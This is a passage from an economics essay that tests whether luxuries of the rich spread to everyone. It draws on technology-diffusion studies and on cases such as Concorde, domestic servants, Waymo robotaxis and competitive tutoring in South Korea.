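International records cover a much longer period, but their usual unit is a whole country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but the lags varied widely. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) attributed 54 percent of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 18 percent to differences between countries. Knowing the technology would therefore have helped a forecaster more than knowing the country, which counts against a rule that applies one timetable to all goods.

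Counting the countries or people that have a technology is also a poor measure of how much they use it. The handbook chapter *Technology Diffusion: Measurement, Causes, and Consequences* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) gives the example of credit cards. Card payments per person depend on how many people have a card and how often each cardholder pays with it, but a count of cardholders captures only the first. The difference in use can be measured by how many years have passed since the United States was last at the same level. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a gap of 41 years, even though Uruguay had long had electricity. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a gap of 13 years.

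Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found a way to separate the date of arrival from the intensity of use. They fitted a curve to the amount of each technology in each country over time. Without its adjustments for income and general productivity, the equation is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag in years. For a given technology, b and c are the same in every country, but D and a differ. A larger D moves the curve to the right, while a, which measures intensity, moves it up or down.

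The logarithm lets us distinguish a late start from a lower intensity of use. Suppose that c is 1 and that a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1910 and another in 1940. In 1950 the first country has had it for 40 years and the second for 10, so if they are otherwise alike, the first uses four times as much. By 2000 the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, and by 2100 it is about 1.2. A late starter's curve therefore rises steeply and then bends towards the others. Comin and Mestieri infer the date of arrival from this bend, and treat any gap that remains after the effect of the late start has faded as a difference in intensity.

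Their data covered 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spindle of 1779 to the internet. The dates of arrival are estimates, and they discarded about a third of them as implausible or imprecise. The average lag among the rest was 42 years. In this table, an early country got the technology sooner than 90 percent of countries, and a late country got it later than 90 percent.

| | Invented | Average lag | Early country's lag | Late country's lag | Years between early and late | Intensity in the average country (West = 100) |
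|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 | 88 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 | 55 | 48 |
| Car | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 | 59 | 27 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 55 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 47 |

These lags start from the year of invention, so they include years when even rich countries had not yet adopted the technology. The gap between early and late adopting countries is closer to what Varian had in mind, and it has shrunk from more than half a century to less than a decade.

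Comin and Mestieri also compared 17 Western countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. With each later year of invention, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by about 0.8 percent in the West and 1.1 percent elsewhere. Their fitted lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach another country, while one invented in 1973 took about 11 and 16 years, respectively. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from over 40 years to 5 or less. That is short enough to fit either of Varian's timetables, but he predicted more than a technology's arrival.

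Intensity of use, by contrast, diverged. Comin and Mestieri estimated that, after adjusting for income, average intensity outside the West was 47 percent of the Western level. This figure was lower for newer technologies, falling by about 0.5 percent for each later year of invention, a rate at which it would halve between technologies invented about 140 years apart. The household goods in the table do not fully fit this trend, since the gap is wider for the car and telephone than for the computer and internet. The smallest gaps are mostly in older technologies, such as spindles, where the average country was at 83 percent, so part of the divergence may reflect a difference between early industrial technologies and all later ones. Comin and Mestieri also tested a single drop around 1860, but a steady decline fitted the data better.

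Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the West and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Like the households in Khan and Ravikumar's model, countries that make less use of a productive technology fall behind in income and then have less to spend on the next one.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in how much they used a typical technology were about five times as large as differences in income, but were shrinking by an average of 4 percent a year, fast enough to halve in 17 years. This result and the previous one can both be true, though they seem opposed. Latecomers catch up in the use of any given technology, as in the example above, but for a newer technology they may level off further below the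 leaders.

The newest technologies may be different. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, extended the method to 31 technologies. The averages were similar, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity in developing economies of 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. But for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, intensity in developing economies was 110, 98 and 135 percent of the advanced level. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo read this as evidence that poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile networks.

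That conclusion is much weaker because of how Fink and colleagues measured access to the three networks. They counted everyone who lives within range of a signal, so a farmer who lives near a 4G mast but owns no phone counts in full. For mobile phones and the internet, where the data are closer to actual use, they estimate average intensities of 43 and 44 percent respectively. Building a mast gives a whole district access at once, which is valuable, but it falls far short of giving everyone what the rich have.

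### From the first tenth of households to half

If a good arrives quickly in poorer countries but its use remains low, it must be spreading quickly to some people there and slowly to the others. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, a study for the Marketing Science Institute, tested this with consumer goods. They followed 15 products, such as microwaves, DVD players and mobile phones, in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010, for a total of 848 product-country pairs. For each pair, they measured how long ownership took to rise from 1 percent of households to 10 percent and to 50 percent. Starting at 1 percent avoids having to guess when a product first went on sale. Earlier studies gave dates for the American microwave that differed by as much as 11 years.

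Products spread faster in rich countries than in poor ones, and faster everywhere in later years. The gap between rich and poor countries in the time to reach 10 percent ownership showed no consistent trend, but the gap in the time to reach 50 percent widened. This widening appeared in both statistical models, but within the years before 2000 in one and between the periods before and after 2000 in the other, so its timing is uncertain. Slower growth in average income, measured in dollars per person, explains part of the widening. After adjustment for income, other trends seemed to be bringing the countries closer together.

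Sood and Van den Bulte suggest that the first 10 percent of buyers in a poor country may belong to a global elite who consume much as rich people do elsewhere. This is a plausible inference, but they had no data on the buyers' incomes. If they are right, the rule predicts well how goods spread from the rich in one country to the rich in another, but poorly how they then spread to the median household. They warn companies against using growth in rich countries to forecast sales to the median household in poor ones.

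Many products also looked unlikely ever to reach 50 percent of households. Sood and Van den Bulte fitted a standard growth curve to each case to estimate the level at which ownership would stop rising. When they repeated their analysis without the cases unlikely to reach 50 percent, only 381 of the 848 remained. Such estimates tend to be unreliable when a product is new and its record is short, so some of the other 467 will have passed 50 percent since. Still, majority ownership looked doubtful in more than half of the cases, even though every product had already reached 1 percent of households.

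The study's data did not include the poorest countries. Its "poor" countries are those the World Bank classes as middle-income, such as India, where Sood and Van den Bulte never observed a product going from 1 to 50 percent of households. They cite an estimate by the economist Branko Milanovic that, in 2008, 97 to 98 percent of Indians had a lower income than the poorest 1 percent of Germans, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A lag of ten or twenty years is realistic for some goods if "poor people" in Varian's sentence means poor Americans, but these records do not support so short a wait for majority ownership among the world's poor.

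### What a count of owners leaves out

All these sources measure whether people own a product or how many there are. The Census Bureau warns that its figures don't cover an appliance's characteristics or condition, and that this omission can cause errors in either direction. Quality usually improves, so a computer that a poor family owned in 2002 was probably better than one a rich family owned in 1992. But low-income households may own older machines that cost more to run, and by 2002 the rich had moved on to newer ones.

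Richer households also owned more of these goods. In 2002 the top tenth of American spenders owned an average of 2.9 colour televisions and 1.4 computers per household, while the bottom tenth owned 1.3 and 0.3. Ten years earlier, the top tenth already averaged 2.4 televisions. One television may be as good as three for watching the news, but it is less clear that one computer shared by several children for homework is as good as one each.

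An appliance's usefulness also depends on services that its owner doesn't control. The Chinese communities in Li and colleagues' survey had power cuts on an average of half a day a week, which makes a refrigerator less useful. Ownership would be even weaker evidence of benefit for a service such as tutoring, where the aim is to learn. Records of pupils' accounts with an AI tutor could show how many pupils had access, which groups got it first and how many days later others followed, but not whether any of them had learned anything.

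The choice of which goods to track also biases the records. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from many rich and poor countries, and statistical offices rarely ask households about things that hardly anyone owns. The freezer is one of the few disappointments on the Census Bureau's list. Most of the evidence on lags therefore comes from goods that had already succeeded, at least somewhere, so it cannot show what share of luxuries become common.

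## Luxuries that did not spread, and how Varian's own predictions turned out

Ownership records mostly leave out luxuries that failed to spread. The well-known failures are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show what can stop a luxury from spreading. Enough time has also passed to check Varian's own forecasts.

### Supersonic flight and private aircraft

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built, carried its first paying passengers in January 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time, and by the end a full-price return ticket cost more than $10,000. On Varian's 2011 timetable, middle-income travellers should have had an equivalent by 1986 and poor ones by 1996. Instead, the airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, even for the rich.

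Fuel use was a large part of why Concorde did not spread. An aircraft burns fuel to overcome drag, which rises steeply near the speed of sound. At cruising speed Concorde got about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about seventeen for a Boeing 747. It used roughly as much fuel to cross the ocean as a 747 carrying four times as many people. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic booms, which left few profitable routes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, too few for the makers to learn to build them cheaply, as producers do in Matsuyama's model. In 2025 President Trump ordered the American regulator to repeal the ban, so the failure may not be permanent.

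The spread of private aircraft stalled. American factories delivered about 35,000 light aircraft in 1946, when some manufacturers expected families to fly as routinely as they drove. They delivered 17,811 in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Lawsuits over accidents had raised the price of new planes, and a private pilot still needed at least 40 hours of training. At the luxury end of the market, the tourism researcher Stefan Gössling and two colleagues counted about 26,000 private aircraft worldwide at the end of 2023, or about one for every 300,000 people.

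Even a very cheap jet would need pilots and somewhere to land. Suppose a runway can take 40 landings an hour. It could receive 6,000 passengers an hour in airliners carrying 150 people each, but only 200 in private jets carrying five each. Giving every airline passenger a private flight would take thirty times as many landings, and lower jet prices would not create the space for them.

The Varian rule doesn't specify which feature of a luxury will spread. Someone who watched rich people fly in 1950 could have predicted that everyone would fly, or that everyone would have a plane. The first prediction has been fairly accurate in rich countries, but few people there own planes. Air travel spread in the form of seats on shared aircraft, at times the airlines chose.

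### Why servants became rare

Domestic service is the closest precedent for a machine replacing a person. Unintended Consequences' *How You're Being Served* retells a story about the management writer Peter Drucker, who noticed that his late grandfather's suits had no pockets except one for a watch. Drucker's grandmother explained that a gentleman used to have a servant walking behind him to carry things.

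| United States | Servants | Servants per 1,000 families |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.51 million | 94 |
| 1910 | 1.87 million | 93 |
| 1920 | 1.49 million | 61 |
| 1930 | 2.03 million | 68 |
| 1940 | 2.10 million | 60 |

In 1900 the United States had one servant for every eleven families, and in 1901 Britain had about one for every five. The share of families with a servant was lower, because some employed several. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, used spending surveys from 1935–36 to show that low-income families in the North and West almost never paid for help in the home. Quite a few richer families there didn't either. Servants were therefore never close to being a mass good, and they became rarer as the country grew richer.

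Washing machines and other appliances can hardly have caused the fall in the ratio of servants to families. Nearly all of the fall in the table came between 1910 and 1920, and at the end of that decade only about a third of American homes had electricity. By 1940, 79 percent had electric light and 44 percent had a mechanical refrigerator, yet the ratio had barely changed since 1920. Censuses of that period counted women's work inconsistently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

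The supply of workers is a better explanation. Stigler (1946), in the appendices to *Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900-1940*, noted that well over half of servants were Black people or immigrants. Some lacked the schooling that commercial employers wanted, and others met discrimination. Social disapproval kept most native-born white women out of domestic work. Many servants had few other choices, so householders could hire them cheaply. The First World War gave some of those workers better options by cutting off immigration and filling factories with orders. After 1940, as more jobs opened to Black women, the total number of servants fell as well.

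Stigler also thought that each family wanted less help because families were smaller and had given up many of the activities they once did at home. Stigler (1946) suggested in *The Characteristics of Servants* that the large differences between countries in the number of servants might depend on how equally incomes were distributed rather than how high they were. This agrees with the simple price model, in which inequality makes servants affordable.

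### What households got instead

Households that had lost their servants did eventually get appliances. They might have gained the clean clothes and hot meals that a servant used to provide, more free time, or higher standards for the same hours of work. The evidence for the clothes and meals and for the higher standards is stronger than the evidence for free time.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that many household inventions saved the labour of everyone except the housewife. With the iron stove, men and boys chopped less wood, and the washing machine replaced a hired laundress. The housewife still did the remaining cooking and washing. By Cowan's reckoning, a middle-class housewife of 1950 could produce alone, without servants, the health and cleanliness that had required a staff of three or four a century earlier.

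Home production is unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and caring for family members. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated the time spent on it by linking old time diaries, in which people recorded what they did all day, to modern surveys. Among women aged 18 to 64, it fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005. Among men it rose by thirteen hours over the whole period, so the average for the two sexes fell by only two or three hours. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, found that the time per person rose slightly when children and older people were included.

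Refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines were already common by 1965, but two thirds of the fall in women's hours came later, while married women were moving into paid work in large numbers. The early diaries covered only some parts of the population, so the first figure is less certain. Hours might also have risen without the machines. Still, a century of mechanisation did not give the average person more time away from housework.

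The loss of servants explains little of this for most families. If each servant worked 60 hours a week, all the servants of 1900 together supplied an average of under six hours a week per family. The few families that had employed servants lost far more help, and appliances were a poor substitute for it. Most families had never had servants, so for them a machine that replaced scrubbing clothes by hand was a real improvement.

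Much of the time saved went into other chores. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, points out that cooking and cleaning took less time over the twentieth century while shopping and especially childcare took more. People drove to large stores further away, and parents expected more of themselves. Households in 2005 also had fewer children than in 1900, so the same hours gave each child more attention. The extra attention is a gain, but a different one from what a family gets by hiring a maid.

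In a 1994 article on the United States and Britain, the economic historians Sue Bowden and Avner Offer found that radio and television, which fill time, spread much faster than time-saving appliances such as vacuum cleaners and washing machines. They concluded that people valued more enjoyable leisure over more leisure time. If so, Varian's list of past successes is a weak guide to his forecasts, because it is mostly entertainment and communication, while chauffeurs and maids save time and effort.

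Some of the servants' work also moved out of the home without disappearing. According to *How You're Being Served*, laundry employed 2.6 percent of American workers about a century ago and employs about 0.9 percent now, while the share working as cooks and food preparation workers rose from 1.4 percent in 1900 to 1.6 percent in 2018. The essay attributes the difference to machines that wash clothes in bulk, whereas somebody still has to make most meals shortly before people eat them. Middle-income families now buy cooked food from restaurants and delivery services, so they pay for part of a cook's working day instead of employing a cook.

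### Goods with no luxury stage

Other goods reached almost everyone without belonging to the rich first. Penicillin is one example, and a forecaster in 1935 could not have predicted it by studying what the rich had. In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge's sixteen-year-old son got a blister playing tennis and died of blood poisoning. His father could have paid for any treatment, but no antibiotic existed. In 1941 doctors in Oxford first tried penicillin on a seriously ill patient, a policeman, who improved but died when the supply ran out. Governments then paid for mass production during the war and gave soldiers priority. The price of a dose in the United States fell from about $20 in 1943 to 55 cents in 1946.

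Vaccines followed a similar course. The United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1955, after a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren, and doctors and nurses vaccinated millions more within months. Unlike buying a dishwasher, vaccinating a child helps protect other families, because the child is less likely to infect them. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for poor children as well as rich ones.

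Free web services skipped the luxury stage because an additional user costs almost nothing and advertisers pay. Varian himself gave some examples in the talk *A Conversation With Google's Hal Varian* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018). People took 80 billion photographs in 2000, at about 50 cents each for film and developing. He estimated that they took 1.6 trillion in 2015, at essentially no cost. Satellite navigation equipment originally cost thousands of dollars, and only truckers and logistics firms could use it, so its first buyers were businesses rather than rich households.

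These services still depend on devices that the rich did have first. A free search engine was of little use to a family without a computer.

### Driverless cars, hired and owned

Even on the slower of Varian's timetables, middle-income people were due to have driverless cars by 2021. That year, the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, were the only place in America where people could routinely hail a car with no driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened its service to the public there in 2020.

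Waymo has grown quickly since. It operated in 15 American cities in October 2026, and it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the number in the previous year (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By late March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). That is about 26 million a year, or one ride every thirteen years for each of some 340 million Americans. In February Waymo (2026) said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year, more than double the March rate. Growth in California has been slower. Regulators' data put rides there at about 357,000 a week in September, up 50 percent in a year (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

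Price is not the main obstacle for people inside the service areas. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported average San Francisco fares from research by Obi, which tracks ride prices.

| | Average fare | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | Nobody |
| Uber | $17.47 | Driver |
| Lyft | $15.47 | Driver |
| Tesla | $8.17 | Safety driver |

A commuter who took 500 Waymo rides a year at this fare would spend about $9,800, which is an eighth of an $80,000 income and far less than a chauffeur's wage. The same number of rides in an Uber with a human driver would cost $8,700. Waymo used to charge 30 to 40 percent more than its human-driven rivals, but Sherwood News reported that the gap had narrowed because Waymo cut its prices and Uber and Lyft raised theirs. Tesla's fare is much lower, but Axios thought the company was probably subsidising it.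 The fare also doesn't show how much removing the driver saves, since California still requires a person in the car.

So removing the driver has not yet made the ride cheaper, although that saving was the reason to expect driverless cars to spread when wages had kept chauffeurs scarce. Fares may not cover costs. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles that quarter without a passenger. Remote staff stepped in about four times for every hundred rides, which takes far less labour than one driver per car. Costs could fall a long way as the fleet grows, and a company may accept losses while it is expanding that it would not accept later.

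Tesla has sold customers the promise of a self-driving car of their own since 2016. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that the latest date for cars customers already own is the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet operates. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) put the fleet at just over 200 cars without safety drivers, in six cities. Tesla also hopes to deliver a few Cybercabs, its purpose-built two-seat robotaxis, to private buyers by the end of 2026. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, described these deliveries as a pilot and reported that every Cybercab built so far was going to Tesla's own fleet.

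The start-up Tensor wants to be the first to sell a fully driverless car to private buyers. Understanding AI's *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving car* describes how the company's marketing chief answered "luxury" when a reporter asked about the price. Each car will carry eight Nvidia processors, a version of which sells for $3,499, so the computing hardware alone could cost $28,000. If Tensor succeeds, rich people will own driverless cars years after ordinary residents of Phoenix began hiring them. That reverses the order the rule assumes, and the lag between rich and ordinary owners has not yet started.

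A self-driving car may already drive more safely than a chauffeur. Waymo (2026) calculated that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The company did this analysis itself, but the difference is large. However, its cars can't go everywhere a chauffeur can. In October 2026, Waymo's service area in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles.

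In his 2018 talk Varian said that we would have driverless cars already "if it weren't for those pesky humans", meaning other drivers and pedestrians. He expected the cars to arrive first in the most uniform surroundings and then spread, which is close to what happened. His more cautious 2011 forecast was a few years early for people in cities that have a driverless car service, and is still wrong for everyone else. His 2013 forecast that everyone would have access in a few more years was wrong.

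Brookings' *The future of mobility* (2018) made a bolder forecast. It predicted that people who bought a conventional car that year and planned to keep it for fifteen years would never buy another conventional car. That forecast can be tested from 2033, when the fifteen years end.

### Cleaning robots and Google Now

Varian's second forecast of 2013, that housecleaning robots would be available soon, was partly true when he made it. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had been on sale since 2002 for about $200. At that price it was never a luxury of the rich, so it fails the order test. It also does only part of a maid's work. The Brookings article describes a happy owner who thought her cleaning robot saved about one hour a week, while a full-time maid works about forty.

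By 2018 Varian had explained well why jobs like gardening are hard to automate. Factory robots succeed, he said, because engineers spent a century arranging assembly lines so that one person in one place repeats the same task. A gardener's job is varied, though not especially skilled. A few million dollars and a few years of research could automate any one of a gardener's tasks, but automating all of them would be extremely difficult. He thought a hotel maid's job was hard to automate too, because rooms have different layouts, and he expected better tools for maids to arrive sooner than robots that could replace them. When the interviewer, Peter Orszag, objected that military drones could already enter and map a house, Varian asked what the army had paid to develop them. He thought more of this work would eventually be automated, but not overnight.

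Varian did not mention in these remarks the forecast he had made five years earlier. The remarks and the forecast are consistent only if "housecleaning robots" meant machines that do one chore, and in that case the robots would not replace maids.

In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. A human operator would guide it remotely through tasks it had not learned. In the earlier price model, only the $400,000 household would pay that much, and the middle-income household would follow about eleven years later if the price fell as fast as Varian's 2011 timetable requires. On that reading, a robot that replaces the maid is only now becoming a luxury, and Varian was wrong about the date but may still be right that such robots will spread, provided they turn out to do the work well.

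Google Now, Varian's example of a personal assistant for everyone, arrived in 2012 as free software for Android phones. It showed cards with information its user might need, such as traffic on the way to work or a delayed flight, often before the user asked. Google replaced it with Google Assistant in 2016, and in 2025 announced that its AI model Gemini would replace Google Assistant. Microsoft released its assistant, Cortana, in 2014 and withdrew the Windows version in 2023.

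Of the three machines in the 2013 forecast, the digital assistant came closest to reaching everyone on time, because it was free on phones people already had and rich people had no head start. But it did less than a human assistant, who can take on a problem and telephone, negotiate and rearrange until it is solved. Google Now could notify users that a flight was late, but they still had to rebook it themselves.

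## Goods that lose value when everyone has them, and goods that need a person

Google Now fell short of a human assistant because it did less. But a cheap copy of a luxury can do everything the original did and still be worth less to its owner, because part of the original's value may have come from other people not having it or from the person who provided it. Neither loss shows up when we count owners or compare features.

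### Three ways a good can depend on who else has it

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that economic growth cannot supply to everyone. He never gave a short definition, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from his examples. On this definition, a positional good is scarce, and its supply can't be increased much, if at all, without lowering its quality. Most later writers use the term slightly differently, for a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. This later meaning is more useful for testing the Varian rule because it covers goods that lose value as they spread.

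Hirsch contrasted positional goods with a "material economy" that can keep growing. The material economy includes manufactured goods and any service that machines can take over "without deterioration in quality as it appears to the consumer". On this definition, whether tutoring can spread like television depends partly on what pupils and parents think of a machine tutor. The economist Roy Harrod had drawn a similar line in 1958, two years before Hayek made his exception for personal services. Harrod used the term "oligarchic wealth" for things that only a minority could ever enjoy, including mansions that need many servants.

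Some positional goods are scarce by nature. Nobody can make more Old Masters or more seafront, so their prices rise along with incomes and, as with a full-time servant, poorer households never become able to afford them. Other positional goods are open to more people, but crowding spoils them. Hirsch's example was the undiscovered tourist destination, which loses its appeal when enough tourists find it.

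Other goods signal status. Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, quotes Will Wilkinson's summary that capitalism gives the poor phones, microwaves and cars that work as well as those of the wealthy, but "it is impossible to fit more than ten percent in the top ten percent". The economic historian John Nye argued that as manufactured goods spread, they lose their value as signals, and people who care about rank turn to whatever is still scarce (*Nye on Positional Goods and the Paradox of Growth*, Cato Unbound, 2009). A society can therefore become more equal in what people own while feeling less equal. Wilkinson was more hopeful because he thought people could keep inventing new kinds of status to compete for. New kinds of status may help a keen surfer who doesn't care about cars, but not someone who needs a place at a particular university.

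A status good can spread widely or hardly at all, and its early buyers look much the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from them which will happen. In *Patterns of consumption in socio-economic models with heterogeneous interacting agents*, Iori and Koulovassilopoulos simulated demand for a good with no practical use among 800 consumers who wanted to imitate richer people, differ from poorer ones and fit in with their equals. For some strengths of these motives, the rich bought first and the fashion then spread down to the poor, faster and faster, before the cycle began again. When the wish to fit in was somewhat stronger, only the rich ever bought the good.

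Status also seems to require an audience. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the shoppers were AI language models. The prices of designer handbags and watches rose when the shoppers also went on simulated first dates, where they could see what others wore, and stayed flat otherwise. The result is plausible for people too. It suggests that a tutoring program used at home would lose little status value if every child had one.

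Finally, some goods help their owner win a contest. A good lawyer is worth more if the other side has a worse one. Coaching for an entrance exam is the most relevant example for AI tutors.

### A contest for 100 places

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that education is partly a good in itself and partly a means of competing for jobs and university places. Its value in that competition depends on having more of it than others. Its other benefits, such as being able to read a novel or understand a mortgage, do not shrink when other people learn the same things.

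An invented example separates the two parts. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 university places, which go to those with the highest scores. Without tutoring, there are ten applicants in each one-point band from 0 to 100. A tutor adds 10 points to anyone's score, even if that takes it above 100. In the middle column, 100 rich families hire tutors. Their children are no better or worse at the test than the others, so before tutoring there is one of them in each band.

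| | Nobody has a tutor | 100 have tutors | All 1,000 have tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for a place | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| Places won with a tutor | – | 19 | 100 |
| Places won without a tutor | 100 | 81 | – |
| Chance of a place with a tutor | – | 19% | 10% |
| Chance of a place without a tutor | 10% | 9% | – |

The 100 applicants with tutors nearly double their chances, from 10 to 19 percent, by taking nine places from the others. When everyone has a tutor, the same people get in as when nobody had one, but all 1,000 applicants have learned enough to score 10 points higher than they would have without one.

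Going without a tutor also becomes risky. If 999 applicants have tutors, the one without needs about 100 points unaided, which only the best applicant could hope for. Mises said that luxuries turn into necessities. Tutoring does so here because families have to buy it just to keep the chance they started with.

A free AI tutor that adds 10 points would still make admissions fairer than in the middle column, because the families who could not pay would regain the nine places. But the rich could then hire a human tutor as well. If the human tutor added another 10 points, their children's chances would return to 19 percent and the other children's to 9 percent. The forecast that everyone will have a good tutor could therefore come true while admissions were as unequal as before.

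The example assumes that the number of places is fixed. If a university expanded to take every applicant above 90 points, it would admit 200 once all applicants had tutors, and each of the 200 would benefit. At the most prestigious universities, expansion would reduce the value of each place, since part of that value comes from how few places there are.

Philosophers disagree about whether parents should be allowed to buy such an advantage. In *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, Brighouse and Swift (2008) argue that parents may read to their children at bedtime but may not pay for a tutor to give them an unfair lead, even if both help the child equally, because reading together is part of a close family relationship and hiring a tutor is not. Their critic Debra Satz replied that many parents pay for lessons because they value learning, or because their child is bored at school.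 That is surely true, but a child whose parents buy mathematics lessons out of love for the subject still displaces the same rival applicant.

Banning tutors would not create any places either. Brighouse and Swift argue that reducing what the best educated have benefits everyone below them, at least in some respect. Tyssedal rejects this with an example of ten people competing for three attractive jobs. If the top three have less education but remain the top three, nothing changes for the other seven. In the admissions example the order does change, so a ban would help nine applicants, but the other 891 untutored applicants would get the same result as before. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, adds that if everyone had equal credentials, employers could not use them to tell applicants apart, and the competition would move elsewhere. It might move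 to something even easier to get with money or family connections.

Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, thinks the whole debate pays too little attention to the benefits of education that have nothing to do with rank. He is probably right about countries with poor schools. Rank is harder to ignore where most pupils already learn a great deal and compete for places at a few famous universities.

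### Tutoring as a contest in South Korea

South Korea has tried both banning tutoring and offering a free alternative. Its military government banned nearly all private tutoring in 1980, but some families kept hiring tutors in secret. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000.

The South Korean government's annual survey found that 80 percent of schoolchildren received private tuition in 2024, much of it in classes at private academies called *hagwon*. The total cost was 29.2 trillion won, or about $20 billion. Even among families earning less than 3 million won a month, 58 percent of children took part. Tutoring therefore passes the test of reach, but poorer families still spend far less on it. Families earning at least 8 million won a month spent an average of 676,000 won a month on each child, more than three times the 205,000 won spent by those earning less than 3 million.

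The free alternative resembles an early version of the AI tutor. Since 2004 the public broadcaster EBS has offered free online lectures for the university entrance exam. From the exam held in late 2010, the government linked about 70 percent of the questions to EBS material, so that no one would need a *hagwon* to prepare. Private spending fell from about 21.6 trillion won in 2009 to 17.8 trillion in 2015, partly because there were fewer pupils. It then rose to its 2024 level even as the number of pupils kept falling. A good AI tutor might replace more private teaching than EBS did because, unlike a lecture, it can answer a pupil's questions. But families who want their child to be ahead of the others have a reason to pay for something extra, however good the free version is.

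None of these figures shows how much of the spending is purely competitive. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) estimated this indirectly in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*. They built a model in which parents care how their child's education compares with other children's, and fitted it to Korean data. When one family spends more, the others feel they must keep up, which makes each child more expensive. Without this concern for rank, the model's birth rate would be 28 percent higher. The estimate depends on its assumptions about what parents want, but it suggests that competition over tutoring can cost enough to affect how many children people have.

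### How much people care about rank

Surveys try to measure how much people care about being ahead of others by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put such questions to 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one world, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

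The answers differed greatly from one good to another. In the main 1998 results, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, people cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in vacation time. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) reported a later survey that found health and safety among the areas where rank mattered least. This supports the forecast about doctors, because most people want to be well, and their neighbour's recovery takes nothing away from their own.

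Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions and also let them say they had no preference. For income, 32.8 percent chose to have less money as long as it was more than others had. The share choosing the relative advantage was 25.3 percent for leisure and 16.4 percent for debt. A child's IQ came close behind income, and it was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. Parents who feel this way about intelligence would presumably welcome an AI tutor that made all children cleverer, but they would prefer one that helped only their own.

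People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, which supports Behringer and colleagues' view that the answers reflect a concern for rank. But these choices were hypothetical, and *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and that people's actual behavior shows an interest in real income. Survey design may partly explain the gap between half of respondents at Harvard and a third in Germany, since the German survey used different sums and offered a third answer.

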